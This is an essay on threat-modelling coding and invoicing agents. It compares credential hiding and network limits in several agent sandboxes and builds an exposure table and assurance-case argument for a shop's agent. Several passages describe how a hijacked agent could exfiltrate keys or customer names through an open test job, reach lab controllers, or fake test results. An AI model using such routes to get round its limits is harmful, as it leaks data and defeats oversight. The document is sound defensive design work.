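Koda is a coding agent that runs on the developer's own machine. Its *Sandbox* document lists as an accepted risk that a sandboxed command can read the developer's SSH key or cloud credentials and could send them to a stranger. Koda's developers call blocking those reads "security theater" while the network is open, because the model could also get tokens from environment variables or by asking a command-line tool to print them. They consider network limits the proper remedy. claude-sandbox hides nearly all the same files, even though it lets Claude contact any site on the internet. Apache Magpie, the open-source project whose agent set-up was discussed in the host machine section, both hides credential files and limits network access.

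| | claude-sandbox | Koda | Apache Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential files | Hidden, except Claude's own login and the GitHub and GitLab tokens | Readable, except Koda's own store of API keys | Hidden from the agent and its sandboxed commands |
| Internet | Open | Limited according to one passage, open according to another | Listed domains only |
| Main reason | A hidden key can't leak | Hiding keys is useless while data can leave | Each limit covers gaps in the other |

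What an attacker can gain by stealing keys is

*X* = ⋃<sub>*k* ∈ *K*</sub> opens(*k*) if data can leave, and nothing if it can't

where *K* is the set of keys the agent can read and opens(*k*) is what each one gives access to. Koda's developers want to stop data from leaving, and claude-sandbox's developers want to shrink *K*. Either would be enough if it were complete.

Hiding some credentials helps even if others stay readable, but Koda's argument treats hiding as all or nothing. If the agent could read three keys and the developer hides two, an attacker can steal only the third, unless the agent can get the hidden keys another way. That exception is Koda's strongest point, because hiding a token file achieves little if a command will print the token. But it's a reason to close the other routes as well. claude-sandbox, for example, also clears the environment variables.

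Koda's developers also weaken their case by blocking all access to Koda's own API keys, although the network is just as open for those. They explain that these keys have no legitimate use inside the sandbox, whereas command-line tools seem to need the other credentials. That is a fair reason to leave a key readable when the task uses it, but not to leave a cloud key readable while the agent fixes documentation. Apache Magpie keeps the GitHub token from the agent by running GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox, where the tool can still read the token. However, the sandbox's network limits then don't apply to the tool.

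Koda also argues that a read outside the project does no irreversible damage, because it only shows the model something the developer watching the screen can see too. But the model provider also receives the text, and there may be nobody watching.

claude-sandbox has the better argument for the keys it hides. For the GitHub token it is in the same position as Koda, because Claude can read the token and contact any site. claude-sandbox's *Threat model* calls the code-hosting tokens its largest deliberate exposure. It recommends a token for one repository that expires within 7 to 30 days and can't edit workflows, but the tool doesn't enforce any of this. A developer whose task doesn't involve uploading can turn on a setting that keeps the tokens out of the sandbox altogether.

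### A verdict reversed in five weeks

claude-sandbox's developers have also changed their minds about the network. On 11 May 2026, in claude-sandbox's *5. Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026), they explicitly declined to filter traffic and told users who needed a filter to put one around the container. They accepted that a hijacked session could see the host's network addresses and routes, which they classed as a disclosure of information.

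On 18 June claude-sandbox started blocking private and link-local addresses by default because its users work on networks with laboratory equipment, some of it still using default passwords (*15. Jail Claude’s egress in a per-process netns with a routing allowlist*, 2026). The equipment includes controllers that move machinery, so a hijacked session that reached one could cause a physical accident. The record mentions a motivating "incident" but doesn't describe it, so it's unclear whether a session had reached a device or the developers had only seen that it could.

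The May record already showed that a session could reach internal services. By June the developers had learned nothing new about the route, but they had changed their view of the worst misuse and now judged the exposure by what an attacker could do instead of what an attacker could learn.

The reversal is partial because the internet remains open. The developers say it changes the old default but not the reasoning behind it, since the filter still sits around the tool. That's a fair description of the design, but the May decision also relied on users to add their own filter, and a default block would be unnecessary if they could be relied on to do that. Claude now won't launch if the block can't start, whereas Koda logs a warning and runs without its sandbox.

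### The invoicing agent's table

The shop needs more columns than any of these projects use, because it has to decide whether to run an agent, whereas they describe a tool. Its table has two halves. This one covers what the agent can do:

| Resource | Access | Worst misuse | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Runs any command, writes to a fresh clone and a temporary folder | Attacking the host, faking test results | Edit and test the code |
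| Invoicing repository | Reads code, uploads branches with its own prefix, opens draft pull requests | Getting a harmful line into production | Deliver repairs |
| Test job | Each upload starts a job that runs the agent's code | Sending out anything the code contains | Check repairs in the pipeline |
| Package registry | Downloads libraries | Adding a malicious library to the service | Replace broken versions |
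| Staging logs | Searches and reads one log group | Publishing customers' names and invoices | Find the cause of errors |
| Staging pods | Lists and deletes pods in one namespace | Keeping staging down | Restart a hung service |
| Model provider | Sends the text of every step | Giving an outside company data it shouldn't have | Run the model |

The other half records the limits and the decisions, as they stood on 12 January:

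| Resource | Limit and where it is enforced | Residual exposure | Verdict | Owner | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor; host's proxy; deletion after each build | Escape through a flaw in the hypervisor | Accept | Head of platform | Test script couldn't reach the host or a private address | 12 July |
| Invoicing repository | GitHub: one-hour token, protected main branch, required review | A harmful line that the reviewer misses | Accept | Head of invoicing | GitHub rejected a push to main and a workflow edit | 12 April |
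| Test job | GitHub: read-only token, no secrets. Job's firewall: GitHub and the registry only | Source code sent to an attacker's GitHub account | Accept | Head of invoicing | Test script found no secrets and couldn't open an outside site | 12 April |
| Package registry | Internal copy that accepts only downloads | A malicious library that the reviewer misses | Accept | Head of platform | Registry refused an upload | 12 July |
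| Staging logs | AWS: two read operations on one group | Customer records in a pull request or on the internet | **Refuse** | Head of data protection | A search of one day's log found customers' names | Before any use |
| Staging pods | Cluster role; hourly limit in the restart tool | Several short outages | Accept | Head of platform | Cluster refused to patch a deployment | 12 July |
| Model provider | Proxy: model requests with the session's token only. Contract: limits on storage | Code and log lines on the provider's systems | Accept, without customer records | Head of invoicing | Proxy rejected another account's key; signed contract | 12 July |

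The staging logs row fails even though the agent can perform only two read operations on one log group. A hijacked agent could copy customers' names from the logs into a test script and have the test job send them to an attacker's GitHub account, because the job's firewall has to allow GitHub. Nobody can take the names back, so the head of data protection rejects the row without estimating how likely such a leak is.

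The shop could have the log tool remove names, but a filter would miss some of them. It decides to take the real customers out of staging instead:

| Column | First version | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One log group | A new log group, which contains nothing from before the change |
| Worst misuse | Publishing customers' names and invoices | Publishing error messages about invented customers |
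| Limit and where it is enforced | AWS: two read operations | The same, plus a staging database filled with invented records |
| Residual exposure | Customer records in a pull request or on the internet | Details of how the service works, or a secret that a program starts printing |
| Verdict | Refuse | Accept |
| Evidence | A search found customers' names | A search for every real customer's name found none; nobody can load production data into staging |
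| Review | Before any use | 12 April |

The new log group matters because the old one still holds months of real names. The redesign also makes the model provider's row acceptable, since the agent no longer has customer records to send. Some faults appear only with real data, however, and a developer will have to investigate those herself.

### From the table to a decision

A finished table doesn't by itself justify running the agent. The argument from one to the other has five premises:

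1. The table lists everything the agent can reach or cause.
2. Each row is accurate.
3. The limits hold.
4. Each residual exposure is tolerable.
5. The residual exposures are tolerable together.

All five premises have to be true for the argument to work, so moderate doubts about each add up. If the shop is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, it should be only 59 per cent sure (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that all of them are true. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. If a premise is false, the table no longer shows that the agent's exposure is tolerable, though the agent won't necessarily do harm.

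#### Completeness and accuracy

An exposure table can omit exposures that its author overlooked, and testing the listed rows won't find them. PocketOS, for example, could not have listed a token's ability to delete data, because it didn't know about it. Docker's main list of what crosses into its sandboxes omits the connection to the developer's SSH agent, which appears only further down the same page. claude-sandbox's list is incomplete by design because it covers only deliberate exposures, and its developers state that Claude can reach anything the defences don't cover.

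The best reply is to start with an empty environment and list what goes in. The shop builds its virtual machine from one definition file, so it can generate part of the table from that file and search the running machine for anything extra. Neither step finds programs elsewhere that act on the agent's output, such as a workflow that another team adds to the repository. To find those, the shop has to ask the owner of each system that receives the agent's output.

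Rows can also be wrong from the start, because people tend to write down what they meant to set up. For example, one passage in Koda's documentation lists the sandbox's outbound network policy among the protections against stolen credentials, while another describes network restriction as work still to be done. A team that copied the first passage into its table would record a limit that may not exist.

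The shop should therefore fill in each row from the running system. For example, one command in Docker's sandboxes lists the network rules in force on that machine, which can differ from the documented defaults. Somebody should then try to exceed the access listed in the row, and the evidence column records that attempt. This test takes longer than reading the settings, but it also catches permissions that allow more than their names suggest.

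#### Limits that hold

A limit may pass every test a team runs and still fail against an attacker. claude-sandbox's *Locked-down defences* is a good model for an evidence column because it links nearly every defence to a numbered check that users can run again. However, the block on private addresses has no check of its own, because the developers reason that a network fault would make Claude fail on first use and somebody would notice.

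That reasoning dates from May, when the network was open and the likely fault was a lost connection. Since June the dangerous fault has been a missing block, and Claude would work normally without it. The launcher stops if a command that sets up the block fails, but a command can succeed and still leave a gap. While designing the block, the developers found that blocking the private ranges would leave the local network reachable, because a more specific route took precedence. They corrected the design. Before adopting it, they tried to remove the block from inside the sandbox and failed, but they tested only one version on particular machines.

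The shop can answer the objection by repeating the important tests at every launch, for example by trying to reach a private address and stopping the launch if anything responds. For losses that nobody can undo, it can also use two limits that different systems enforce, so that one fault can't cause the loss by itself. The redesign in the log row follows this approach, since a gap in the test job's firewall would no longer expose any customers. Neither method proves that a limit will hold, but the shop would learn about ordinary faults before an attacker did.

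#### Verdicts that mean something

A table can list the right exposures and still reach the wrong verdicts about them. Some tables leave the difficult exposures to the user. claude-sandbox has a column for mitigations left to the user, and Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing commands and code before approving them. Most testers in Anthropic's own study approved a clearly dangerous command, so a row that relies on user review can describe a limit that provides little protection.

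Suppliers can reasonably list a gap as "out of scope" in their tables, because they don't control the user's machine and naming a gap is more honest than implying protection. The shop can't do this in its own table, because it is the user. It has to give each gap a row with an owner and a limit, or treat the gap as a reason not to use the tool.

A harder problem is that somebody may write the verdicts after the company has decided to deploy. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Their safety case, which was meant to find the hazards, missed the one that destroyed the aircraft.

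The more often an owner refuses intolerable exposures, the stronger her acceptance is as evidence that an exposure is tolerable. If she accepts every tolerable exposure and 95 per cent of the intolerable ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that an exposure is tolerable by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. If she still accepts every tolerable exposure but only half of the intolerable ones, her acceptance doubles the odds.

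The shop can't remove this pressure, but it can set the standard for each row before anyone fills in the verdicts, and let someone who gains nothing from the launch decide. The head of data protection is a better judge of the staging logs than the developer who wants to read them. A refused row is some evidence that the process works, although an author could add one for show. The log row is more convincing because the refusal led to a change in the staging system, which anyone at the shop can check.

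#### Everything together

Exposures that are tolerable one at a time may not be tolerable together, as the staging logs and the test job showed. Seven rows form 120 combinations of two or more (2<sup>7</sup> − 7 − 1), and nobody will review them all. It is more practical to trace possible attacks through the table. OpenClaw's threat model does this with three attack chains, one of which runs from a malicious add-on, past the marketplace's checks, to stolen credentials. The shop can mark which properties from Meta's Rule of Two each row gives the agent, then examine the paths that connect the rows.

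That still covers only one agent. If the payment team runs its own agent on the same cluster, each team's table can be sound while one agent's output becomes the other's input. Whoever owns a shared resource should therefore keep a list of every agent that uses it. Some paths will still be overlooked, so this premise deserves the least confidence.

### Safety cases and authorisation to operate

Many engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The broader term, assurance case, also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The writer starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test result. An exposure table contains much of the evidence for such a case, and the five premises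 are a small version of the argument.

An assurance case can also reveal harms that a table misses, because it starts from a claim. The shop's table has a row for the repository but none for the test that checks that customers can't open each other's invoices. The agent deleted that test at a developer's request. Someone arguing that customers can't see each other's invoices would have to ask what could defeat that claim, and would soon think of the test. The shop could then require a second reviewer for changes to the test. A full assurance case for every agent would be too much work for most companies, but the shop can write one for each of the two or three losses it fears most.

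In the United States, federal agencies use a more formal procedure, NIST's risk management framework. A senior official must grant a system an authorisation to operate before it goes into use. The official receives a plan that describes the system and its controls, an assessor's report on whether the controls work, and a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses. The official can authorise the system, attach conditions or refuse. The authorisation either ends on a set date or continues as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains acceptable.

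The shop's table contains much of the same information in a few hundred words. Its limits correspond to the plan, its evidence to the assessor's report and its redesigned row to the list of weaknesses to fix. But three different people own the rows, and none of them has accepted the combined exposure. The federal procedure gives the whole decision to one official, and the shop should do the same by having a director sign the completed table. It should also appoint a separate assessor, perhaps an engineer from the payment team who spends a day trying to get past the limits.

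An official can sign a long file as carelessly as a developer can click through approval prompts. But the procedure includes refusal as a formal outcome and makes a named person answerable for the decision.

### When to reopen the table

Because an acceptance lapses when the system changes, some events should send the shop back to the table before the review date:

| Event | What to look at again |
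|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool, permission, mounted folder or network destination | That row and every path through it |
| The contents of a resource change, for example when a team loads real data into staging | That row's worst misuse and verdict |
| Another program starts to act on the agent's output | Completeness, then the row for the output |
| The shop changes the model or the harness | Tests of every limit that depends on the harness, and any estimate of how often the agent errs |
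| A test of a limit fails, or the agent gets round one | Every row that relies on that limit |
| Another company has an accident with a similar set-up | The row that would have failed in the same way |
| An owner leaves | Her rows, which need a new owner's decision |

Many of these changes are small enough to escape notice. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells developers to look up a blocked request in the log and, if the project needs the domain, allow it with one command. The university also warns that each extra folder widens what the agent can read or change. The shop can keep such settings in a file whose changes only the row's owner can approve, so the owner sees every change to the access.

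Tighter limits on the access listed in a row may also take effect later than people expect. An existing Docker sandbox, for example, keeps its old mounts until somebody recreates the sandbox. The shop starts a new virtual machine for every failed build, so its changes apply from the next failed build.

Fixed review dates are for changes that produce no event, such as a server that slowly fills with forgotten credentials. Apache Magpie recommends checking the agent's tool servers every quarter and reviewing the allowed domains whenever somebody adds a tool or skill. The shop's three-month and six-month dates follow the same pattern, and the shorter interval applies to rows where a mistake could reach customers or publish code.

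Dates in a table are easy to ignore, but the program that starts the agent's sessions can enforce them by not issuing a token for any row whose date has passed. If nobody has reviewed the repository row by 12 April, the agent stops repairing builds that morning, and the head of invoicing will probably hear about it before noon.
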